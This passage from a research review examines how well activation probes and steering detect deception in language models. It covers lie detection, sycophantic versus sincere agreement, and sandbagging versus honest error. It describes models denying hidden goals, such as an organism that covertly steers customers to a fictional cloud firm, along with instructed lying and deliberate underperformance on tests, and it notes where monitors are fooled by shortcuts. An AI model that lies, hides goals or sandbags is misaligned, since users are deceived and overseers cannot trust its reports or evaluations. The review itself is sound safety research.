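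The words of the denial offer a simpler explanation. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses do, according to Al Zami and colleagues. Consider a detector that ignores activations and gives every denial a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

½ × (1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

A detector that treated denials as a sign of honesty would have an AUROC of 0.084, so a result of 0.12 could come from how a probe reacts to phrases such as "I do not know". Very high scores are not much more informative. At layer 40, random directions often do well on this dataset, and the range covering 95% of them extends up to 0.926. The same probe-training recipe gave 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, yet the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

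Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only responses with identical wording, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe still reached 0.779, slightly above 0.733, the top of the range for random directions. Something other than the wording distinguished the lies, but it could have been the questions, which differed between the lies and the honest denials.

They also subtracted a model's average activations when playing honest characters from its average activations when playing deceptive ones. On Llama, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. But a direction can rank many kinds of lie correctly without being specific to lying. When they left out the hazardous denials, a direction from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, none of them deceptive, scored 0.936, compared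 with 0.917 for the direction from deceptive characters. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the direction from deceptive characters transferred worse than the probes trained on one dataset.

### When one probe fails on another kind of lie

Two kinds of lie may have something in common inside a model even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. These probes worked well on one another's data but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that there is a general truth direction, which training on narrower data had not isolated.

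However, a probe trained jointly on several kinds of lie can succeed even if they have no common component. Suppose that honest answers have the activation (0, 0), lies of one kind have (1, 0) and lies of another have (0, 1). A probe trained only on the first kind learns the direction (1, 0) and can't detect the second. A probe trained on both can learn the direction (1, 1), which gives both kinds of lie a score of 1 and honest answers 0, although the two kinds point in unrelated directions. It would miss a third kind whose direction is unrelated to the first two. Success on a kind of lie absent from the training data is therefore stronger evidence of a shared signature.

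Ying and colleagues also show that the cosine between two probes can be misleading, because it treats all directions alike. They weight it by Σ, a matrix that records how much the test activations vary in each direction:

similarity = (wₐᵀ Σ w_b) / √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ × w_bᵀ Σ w_b)

For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If activation variance is 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, their weighted similarity is 0.998, and they rank examples almost identically. Weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The cosines of about 0.5 between instructed and spontaneous deception are therefore less informative than the transfer results.

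Some transfer results suggest a shared signal. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on role-play lies and on a bluffing game worked on each other's data, with a mean score of 0.873 within model families. A probe trained on English lies separated lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between model families was weaker once the researchers controlled for length. Both the role-play and the game call for falsehoods, so a shared reaction to that request could explain part of the transfer.

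### Falsehoods that a transcript cannot reveal

The strongest positive results come from probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The probes target only known falsehoods, which excludes misleading truths. Each falsehood in the training data contradicts an earlier part of the conversation or common knowledge.

The researchers took about three quarters of the transcripts from existing datasets and added a follow-up question to these, such as "Did you answer accurately?" They paired both honest and false first answers with each possible reply to the follow-up.

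| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | True |
| Honest | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | True |

A probe that recognised only a false first answer, or only the word "Yes", would be right in half of these cases. To do better, a probe has to use information about whether the reply fits the answer before it. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

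They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could identify only by knowing something about the model. One test used multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral trials. The researchers then added a hint towards a different answer and paired responses that followed the hint with responses to the same question that did not. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the strongest probe separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly. But because the hint points away from the model's own answer, a probe could also succeed by detecting agreement with the hint.

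Another test used 90 political questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. A separate AI model labelled the answers by reading them, so a reader who knows the facts can identify the falsehoods from the text. The test is realistic for someone whose only monitor is censored in the same way, but a probe might have learned to recognise the official position rather than deception.

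Hidden goals are a better test, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the belief-verified organisms from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth. The eighth steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with customers on the free tier.

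| What the model denies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five hidden goals, including the one for Bird Labs | 0.904–0.997 |
| Knowing that the user is male | 0.83 |
| Knowing that the user is female | 0.81 |
| Underperforming in maths | 0.63 |
| The Bird Labs goal, when speaking to a free-tier customer | 0.75 |

The last two results may not be failures of the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona does not believe it has the goal, and that the maths organism may not believe it underperforms unless it sees an example. When they put an example in the conversation, the AUROC for the maths organism rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but only independent evidence of what the models believed could settle whether the probe had failed.

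A method with no trained probe did about as well on hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares how strongly the model leans towards admitting or denying a lie. Hopkins and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 by prompting the much larger Qwen3-235B to detect lies. The common factor may be the model's ability to judge its own answer, which a follow-up question brings out. Different kinds of lie could still leave different traces when the model tells them.

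### Model size, target and training breadth

Probes seem to work better on larger models. Every FIBS probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend for prompted lies. But size can't explain the contrasting results on hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues' two activation probes had median balanced accuracies of only 0.52 and 0.65 on organisms with 27 billion parameters, while the largest FIBS probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on a set made up mostly of the same organisms. These figures are not directly comparable because balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Part of the difference may also come from how the two teams selected the denials, since the untrained method did well in the second study too.

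Studies disagree partly because they target different kinds of deception. A probe for false statements shouldn't flag Mr Bronston's answer, which was literally true, and Natarajan and colleagues also studied partial truths and concealment. But Liars' Bench defines a lie narrowly, as a statement that the model believes to be false, and many probes still fail on it. A narrow target makes a shared signature more plausible, but a probe may still miss it.

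Training breadth is the most promising explanation, though the evidence is indirect. On a test in which agents secretly pursue side tasks, the FIBS probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. Every training set contained all 28 families, however, so the experiment measured the effect of adding examples rather than families. Al Zami and colleagues compared breadth more directly. Their probe trained on several datasets together averaged 0.850 on Llama, against 0.732 for probes trained on one. But adding kinds of lie did not help in the studies by Hopkins and colleagues and by Moustafa and colleagues, though the latter's mixture had only 1,000 examples in total and therefore few of each kind.

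More flexible probes may also need the right data to be useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that larger probes did better on unseen kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, but access to more of the model's layers did not always help. With FIBS, a simple linear method came within 0.05 of the most complex probe on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear method scored 0.89 and the complex probe scored 0.98.

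Added examples may help a detector more by ruling out shortcuts than by adding variety. If lies differ from honest answers in a different superficial way in each of six datasets, a detector trained on them could learn six shortcuts. The paired replies in FIBS remove two obvious shortcuts from most of the data. Researchers could test whether removing shortcuts matters more than variety by holding the number of transcripts constant, varying the number of families, and training with and without the paired replies.

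## Sycophantic agreement versus sincere agreement

Researchers usually tell sycophantic agreement from sincere agreement by checking whether the user's claim is true. Every example of sycophantic agreement is, by this test, also a false answer, so a detector trained on such examples may have learned to recognise falsehood rather than deference.

### The agreement grid

Vennemeyer and colleagues sort responses to a problem such as 18 − 12 into four cases, by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct.

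| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

They built nine datasets of this kind, one on arithmetic and eight on simple facts and comparisons. They kept a question only if the model gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 neutral samples and clearly preferred it to the next best answer. They then found a direction for each kind of agreement by taking the difference in means at the last token between responses showing that kind of agreement and all other responses.

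In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement almost coincide in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07, and after layer 30 they move somewhat closer again. The AUROC for detecting each kind of agreement is about 0.6–0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and rises above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

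In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier recognised disagreement 99.8% of the time, but it labelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine agreements as sycophantic. In the late layers, it labelled more than 92% of each kind correctly.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered models with these directions, adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering with the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points and other behaviours by about 1 point at most. Steering against genuine agreement changed its rate by 9 points and other behaviours even less. They conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately and that steering can change one without the other.

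### Deference or falsehood

Among responses that agree with the user, the labels "sycophantic" and "false" always coincide, as truth and the prescribed answer did in Jayabahu's game. Including disagreements partly separates the labels, because an incorrect disagreement is false but not sycophantic. A detector of falsehood alone would score it as high as a sycophantic agreement. With equal numbers of the four cases (correct and incorrect agreements and disagreements), such a detector could reach an AUROC of at most 0.83 for sycophantic agreement, well below 0.97. The Llama results include twice as many disagreements as either kind of agreement, which suggests that the data covered all four cases.

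However, a direction that combines agreement and falsehood would pass this test without representing any wish to please. Suppose activations have two perpendicular components. The first is 1 when the model agrees with the user and 0 when it disagrees. The second is r when the model's answer is false and 0 when the answer is true.

| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, r) |
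| Genuine agreement | (1, 0) |
| Correct disagreement | (0, 0) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (0, r) |

Subtracting the average of the other three rows gives ⅔(1, r) for sycophantic agreement and ⅔(1, −r) for genuine agreement. The angle between these directions depends only on r:

cosine = (1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

If falsehood has only a weak effect on early layers (r = 0.07, for example), the cosine is 0.99, and it falls to 0.07 if r grows to 0.93 by the middle layers. A model that represented only whether it was agreeing and whether its answer was true could therefore produce both published values.

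The same model could explain the selective steering. Adding the sycophantic direction would push the language model towards both agreement and falsehood. These pushes both favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so little changes.

The design also left little room for side effects, because Qwen already agreed with nearly all correct claims and almost no incorrect ones before steering. Steering towards sycophancy could therefore barely raise genuine agreement, and steering against genuine agreement could barely lower sycophantic agreement.

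Because the starting rate was low, the model would rarely have produced sycophantic responses itself, so the researchers must have supplied most of those used to find the direction. The direction may therefore reflect how the model processes a false answer placed in its own turn, rather than what happens when it gives in to a user.

Some of the controls are relevant to this question, but none settles it. Keeping only questions the model can answer rules out ordinary ignorance, but it also ensures the model has the information to recognise the false answers. Two datasets use negated statements, which makes it harder for a direction to succeed by relying on familiar word pairs, but the answer's truth still varies with the label.

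Tests on two other benchmarks avoid the problem with starting rates. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before steering. Strong steering with the sycophantic direction moved this rate to between 45.3% and 52.7%, while correct agreement changed by at most 0.2 points. In longer conversations, steering with a direction learned from that benchmark made the model stop challenging a user's false assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average. But the sycophantic answers in both tests still involve false claims.

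*THESIS-MoE* (2026) controls for whether the answer is false. It defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. To find a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations, it supplies an answer and compares the activations with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. The supplied answer is the same in both cases, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the effect of its being false. The remaining difference is the effect of the user's opinion, which could still be either deference or use of the opinion as evidence.

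### Agreeing with both sides

Another way to identify sycophancy is to test whether a model agrees with contradictory opinions. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama 3 8B in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees both times is probably following the user. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so it seems to have a stable preference. Its agreement would have looked sycophantic if only the first claim had been tested.

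Buchan tested 25 topics, from matters of taste to established facts such as the shape of the Earth. The model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics, most of them matters of taste. Buchan then computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and added it to the model's activations while the model answered.

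Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89% in relative terms, while agreement with true statements started at 96% and fell by 14%. The direction affected sycophantic agreement much more, but it also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. A conventional test would have missed this side effect because it would have covered only the flat-Earth claim, which the model hardly ever agreed with in the first place.

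The two kinds of agreement could have differed in firmness despite their similar starting rates. If a model's agreement depends on a score x through 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a score of 2.6 gives 93% agreement and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. These rates could look much the same in 20 trials. Lowering both scores by 4.8 reduces the first rate to 10% and the second only to 77%. The same change in score could therefore affect the two rates very differently only because the model was more confident about the facts. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may indicate shallow agreement rather than sycophancy.

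The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main experiment used a prompt that described the model as a friend having a casual conversation. Without this description, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, and weaker steering reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a reduction of only 3% in the friendly conversation.

### Why a readable difference may not be controllable

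Buchan found that activations before sycophantic and sincere agreement varied along different sets of directions. The overlap between the two sets was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both sets.

The difference between the sets may reflect their topics rather than sincerity versus deference. One set mostly concerns cats, coffee and the seasons, while the other concerns vaccines, the Moon landing and the shape of the Earth. Dividing the examples at random mixes these topics, so it would produce more similar sets even if the model represented all agreement in the same way. A stronger test would compare sincere and sycophantic agreement on the same topics.

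Even a real difference between sycophantic and factual agreement might not help with steering. Suppose that activations are (1, 1) before sycophantic agreement, (1, −1) before factual agreement and (−1, 0) before disagreement. A probe that uses the second number separates the two kinds of agreement perfectly. But subtracting their average, (1, 0), from the disagreement activation gives a steering vector of (−2, 0). Adding it pushes both kinds equally towards disagreement and leaves the second number unchanged.

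Choosing a direction that changes the second number would help only if later layers use that number to produce the answer. They may not, even if a probe can read it. In Jayabahu's game, a probe could read the secret bit perfectly, but adding the probe's direction changed almost none of the lies.

A developer could still use a difference that a probe can read, by steering the model only when the probe detects sycophancy. That difference is enough for a detector that only raises an alarm.

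Buchan's result is consistent with the selective steering by Vennemeyer and colleagues. Buchan's direction contrasts agreement with disagreement, so it should affect agreement in general. It also comes from layer 8, before the model starts its answer, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found a clear separation between sycophantic and sincere agreement only in later layers, at the end of the response.

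### The same heads, different directions

Some researchers look for sycophancy in attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. Each head writes its own vector to the residual stream, so researchers can test separately whether two behaviours use the same heads and whether those heads write in the same directions for both.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a sycophancy probe on each attention head and compared its direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier research. In Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine between the two directions was −0.22, and the 32 most informative heads for each overlapped by 32%. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but didn't reduce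 how often it gave up correct ones. Steering against sycophancy reduced these reversals from 40.7% to 34.4%, with little effect on the accuracy of first answers.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reaches a different conclusion from twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between two conditions:

importance = length of (average output in condition 1 − average output in condition 2)

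The sycophancy comparison used prompts in which the user stated either a wrong or a correct opinion about a trivia question. The factual falsehood comparison used false and true statements. The two comparisons shared between 40% and 87% of their top attention heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma 2 2B, they shared 13 of the top 15, when about one would be expected by chance. The top heads for sycophancy also overlapped with those for instructed lying, by 25–74% in seven models.

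When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on factual statements barely changed. Pandey concludes that these heads signal that the user is wrong, and that sycophantic models detect the error but agree anyway.

The overlap between sycophancy and factual falsehood is less surprising given that both comparisons contrast false claims with true ones. Pandey reads the activations before the model answers, and the method as described doesn't select cases in which the model goes on to agree. Heads that respond to false claims would therefore rank highly in both comparisons even in a model that always corrected the user. The overlap with instructed lying is harder to explain this way, because its conditions differ in whether the model is told to say something false.

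Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. A detector that probes these heads might therefore react to the user's mistake whether or not the model gives in.

For the same reason, the signal does not prove that a model detects the error in the specific cases where it agrees. Switching off the heads provides better evidence, since it suggests that their signal normally helps the model resist a false claim.

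Agreement about contested opinions used many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between factual sycophancy and falsehood. Switching off the shared heads had only small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement.

Two tasks can share heads but use separate directions because Pandey's measure of importance ignores direction. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) when a user's factual claim is wrong and by (0, 3) when the model agrees with an opinion. Both changes have length 3, so the head could rank at the top for both tasks, even though the cosine between the two changes is 0.

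Genadi and colleagues' results can differ from Pandey's for another reason, which is that the studies use "sycophancy direction" for different contrasts.

| Study | Examples compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement with a false claim and all other responses | Agreement and truth of the answer |
| Buchan | Disagreement and agreement | Whether the answer is yes or no |
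| Genadi and colleagues | Giving up and keeping a correct answer | Truth of the second answer, and often an apology |
| Pandey | Wrong and correct opinions from the user | Truth of the user's claim |

Genadi and colleagues found a small cosine, which suggests that their direction does not simply represent falsehood, although the models' final answers differ in whether they are true. Their steering results are stronger evidence for this, because Ying and colleagues showed that similar probes can look unrelated when compared by ordinary cosine.

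Models may also differ in how they represent the types of sycophancy relative to each other. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that factual and opinion sycophancy have a more unified representation in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Sycophancy as a response to evidence

A user's statement is evidence, and a model that never revised its answers in response would be of little use. All these studies, however, treat giving in to the user as the error. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy happens when a model gives the user's statement too much weight as evidence.

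Bayes' rule shows how much weight would be appropriate in a simple case. Suppose that a question has two options and a source picks the one the model rejected. Then

new odds = old odds × (1 − source's accuracy) / source's accuracy

If the model is 80% sure of its answer, disagreement from a user who is right 60% of the time should lower its confidence only to 73%, so it should keep its answer. Disagreement from an expert who is right 90% of the time should lower it to 31%, so the model should switch. If the model had been 99% sure, the same expert's disagreement would leave it 92% sure, and it should keep its answer.

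Shapira and colleagues gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a sentence supporting a wrong option. The models adopted that option more often when the sentence came from an expert or a textbook than when it was the user's own opinion, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party.

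A follow-up experiment tested whether the models were trying to please their audience. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions. The models could identify who would see the answer, and they used this information in another task where it affected their score.

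This result is evidence against a calculated attempt to win the user's approval. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing, which a model might have learned from human approval and would follow even when nobody is watching. In both conditions, the models were also told that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any tendency to please a visible user.

Another part of the study suggests that the models weren't responding only to evidence. Some prompts said only that the user wanted an answer to be true, for example because it would help an argument. Such a wish is almost no evidence about the facts, but Llama 3.1 8B gave in to it 57.7% of the time, about as often as to stated beliefs or doubts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave in 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for stated beliefs or doubts. Some of the wording, such as "Please let it be" followed by the answer, resembles an instruction,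 so the models may have been obeying it.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in these two smaller models. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of sycophantic answers:

pruning score = average of −w × (∂loss / ∂w)

The loss is high when the model gives the sycophantic answer a low probability. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, this reduced Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. Most general abilities changed little.

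But pruning also made the models less responsive to good evidence. The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

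In Llama, the useful response fell by 53% and the harmful one by 35%, but in Qwen the harmful response fell more. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using claims from reliable sources instead, about a third were the same as those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two mechanisms seem to be partly shared.

The shared part could be something simpler than a change in beliefs, such as a mechanism that makes a model more likely to repeat whichever option the prompt supports. Llama's results fit this explanation, because pruning reduced its response to suggested answers by 35–53% but its response to doubts, which name no replacement, by only 11–17%. Qwen's results did not show this difference.

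Under either explanation, a model can get a low sycophancy score because it rarely changes its answers. Claude Opus 5 followed the user in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, but Opus also followed credible sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet. On half of these questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) treats sycophancy as either of two failures: changing an answer because someone asserts authority, or failing to respond to evidence in the context. This definition counts an assertion of authority as pressure, whereas Shapira and colleagues treat an expert's statement as evidence. A model that changes its answer because a professor said so would therefore be sycophantic under the first approach but not the second.

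### Yielding under uncertainty

The example with Bayes' rule also shows that a model should give way more easily when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models with questions about medicine, economics and business. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The researchers then offered a new, incorrect option and recorded how often the model switched to it.

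| Questions | Switched, all questions | Switched, H = 0 | Switched, H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when they were uncertain. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the model switched 7% of the time when H was 0 and 77% when H was above 0. Counting every switch as sycophancy therefore exaggerates the problem, but leaving out the uncertain cases lowers the average rates in the table by only two to three percentage points.

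Guo and colleagues assume too much when they call the switches at H = 0 pure sycophancy. A model that gives an answer with probability 97% still has about a 5% chance of giving it in all 100 samples. A model can also be consistent without having strong evidence. Even at H = 0, models tended to switch more often when the new option was plausible or came from an attending physician or a panel of economists, as they would if they were weighing evidence.

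*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) seems to contradict the result about authority. It found that a bare opinion from the user raised agreement with incorrect beliefs to 63.7% on average, but the user's stated expertise changed the rate by less than 5 percentage points for any model. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues attributed the suggestion to a physician or a panel, while *When Truth Is Overridden* varied how expert the user appeared to be. Models may give little weight to a user's own credentials.

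*BASIL* (2025) separates the effect of the information from the effect of the user by first attributing the same belief to someone else:

effect of the user = log-odds with the user's belief − log-odds with a third party's belief

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 20% on its own, 35% when told that a third party believes it and 60% when told that the user does. The third party's belief raises the log-odds by 0.77, and attributing the belief to the user adds another 1.02. Only the second change is specific to the user. *BASIL* also compares the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule would give, because the model's response to a third party's belief can also be too large.

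Uncertainty also affects the labels used to train detectors. Random changes of answer were probably common among the sycophancy examples in Anthropic's study, and a probe trained on such changes might learn to detect uncertainty instead of deference.

### Telling deference from a changed belief

A model that gives the user's answer may be deferring while still representing its own answer as correct, or it may have changed its belief and now represent the user's answer as correct, at least within that conversation. The model's later behavior should differ between the two cases.

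| Test | If the model is deferring | If its belief has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only a private grader sees the answer | It returns to its original answer | It keeps the new answer |
| The user wants a claim to be true but gives no evidence | It adopts the claim | It keeps its original answer |
| A reliable source contradicts the user | It follows the user | It follows the source |
| A later task depends on the answer | It uses the original answer | It uses the new answer |
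| A truth probe reads the user's claim | The claim's score stays low | The claim's score rises |

The results so far support a mixture of explanations. The tests with a private grader and a competing source favour a changed belief, while the effect of the user's wishes favours deference or obedience. But the private-grader test used commercial models, and the test of wishes used two much smaller ones.

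A later task would be better evidence of whether a model's agreement was sincere if it did not mention the disputed claim. After a model has agreed that 18 − 12 = 5, a researcher could ask it to write a packing list for someone who has 18 eggs, uses 12 and packs the rest. If the model listed six eggs, that would suggest it had agreed without believing the claim. Listing five would be weaker evidence of a changed belief, because the model might just be staying consistent with what it had said.

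Asking the user to withdraw the claim would not distinguish sycophantic from sincere agreement, because the model could return to its original answer whether it had merely deferred to the user or had sincerely relied on the user's word.

The most direct internal test would use a truth probe trained on neutral statements and kept fixed. Researchers could repeat one question with the same false claim until the model had sometimes given in and sometimes resisted. If the probe's score for the claim stayed low in both cases, the model would probably be deferring when it gave in. If the score rose only when the model gave in, a changed belief would be more likely. Pandey measured a related signal, but compared wrong claims with correct ones rather than giving in with resisting.

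A probe trained to detect sycophancy directly would also have to work for more than one kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues trained one on cases in which the user suggested a wrong answer in the first message. It was about 99% accurate on similar prompts, but about 51% accurate when the user instead challenged an answer the model had already given. The AUROC in the second case was still around 0.8, so mainly the threshold failed to transfer, as with the Apollo probe on trained organisms.

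## Sandbagging versus honest error

A model may answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia for several reasons. It may not know the answer (ignorance), or it may usually get the question right but make a mistake this time (a slip). It may make up a confident answer with little knowledge behind it (confabulation). Or it may know that the answer is Canberra and choose not to give it, which is sandbagging if the question is part of a test. These causes should lead to differences in the model's activations, its answers to other prompts and the pattern of its mistakes.

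| Cause | Can a probe read the right answer? | Does the right answer return under other prompts? | Which questions go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Only by luck | Mostly hard ones, with scores no lower than chance |
| Slip | Often | Usually, even if the prompt stays the same | A scattering that changes between attempts |
| Confabulation | Sometimes, with low confidence | Sometimes, but the invented answer may also change | Mostly obscure ones |
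| Choice | Usually | Yes, once the reason to underperform is gone | Whichever ones the model's strategy requires |

The right answer can be readable from a model's activations whether the model slips or errs deliberately, so a probe for the right answer can't distinguish the two. Repeating the prompt helps because a slip should often disappear on another run, while deliberate underperformance should continue until the reason for it goes away.

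### Knowledge that a model fails to use

By 2023, researchers had noticed that probes were often slightly better at answering questions than the models they read, and some took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, offered other explanations. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations favours "no". They sorted such disagreements into three groups:

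- confabulation, where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure
- "deception", where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right
- heterogeneity, where the model and the probe each do better on different questions

The tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are tiny by current standards. On a set of claims that required everyday knowledge, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% correct and the probe's predictions were 71.0% correct. On science exam questions, the figures were 84.1% and 88.6%, and combining the two sets of predictions raised accuracy to 90.5%. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe was uncertain. Disagreements in which both were confident were common only in the everyday set, where the probe also made many errors.

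Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and made no claim about intent. Nothing in their tests gave the models a reason to answer wrongly, so even a confident disagreement between probe and answer doesn't prove that the model chose to answer wrongly, since a model can encode information about the right answer and fail to use it.

If a model gives the right answer after training, that doesn't prove it had chosen to withhold the answer before, either. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its own answers became 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe's on the science questions. Training improved the model's performance even though it had not been hiding anything.

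### Lying and hallucination

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separated lies from hallucinations by changing the model's incentives. They define two rates:

hallucination rate = 1 − P(right answer, given no reason to lie)

lying rate = 1 − P(right answer, given a reason to lie)

The lying rate also includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

Huan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Chat formats insert a few tokens to mark the start of the model's turn. When the prompt asked for a lie about Australia's capital, the middle layers were already predicting "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at these tokens. Switching off the MLPs at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. The researchers then searched for the attention heads that mattered most for lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024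 heads reduced its rate of wrong answers to about the hallucination rate.

Instructed lying therefore seems to depend on a small part of this model. But for the head experiment, the researchers chose questions that the model rarely gets wrong under a neutral prompt, so they compared lies with correct answers rather than with hallucinations. The same heads might be active when the model makes something up. Measuring them on questions that the model gets wrong without being told to lie would help settle this.

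### Scoring worse than chance

The idea that a score far below chance reveals hidden knowledge comes from neuropsychology, where examiners use it to detect feigned memory loss. Their questions usually have two possible answers, so someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. The examiner repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

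For a multiple-choice test with n questions and k options each, the probability of getting at most m right by guessing is

P(X ≤ m) = Σ C(n, i) (1/k)ⁱ (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. On 100 four-choice questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The probability of 10 or fewer correct answers is about one in 7,300. The probability of 11 or fewer is also below one in a thousand, but the probability of 12 or fewer is just above it.

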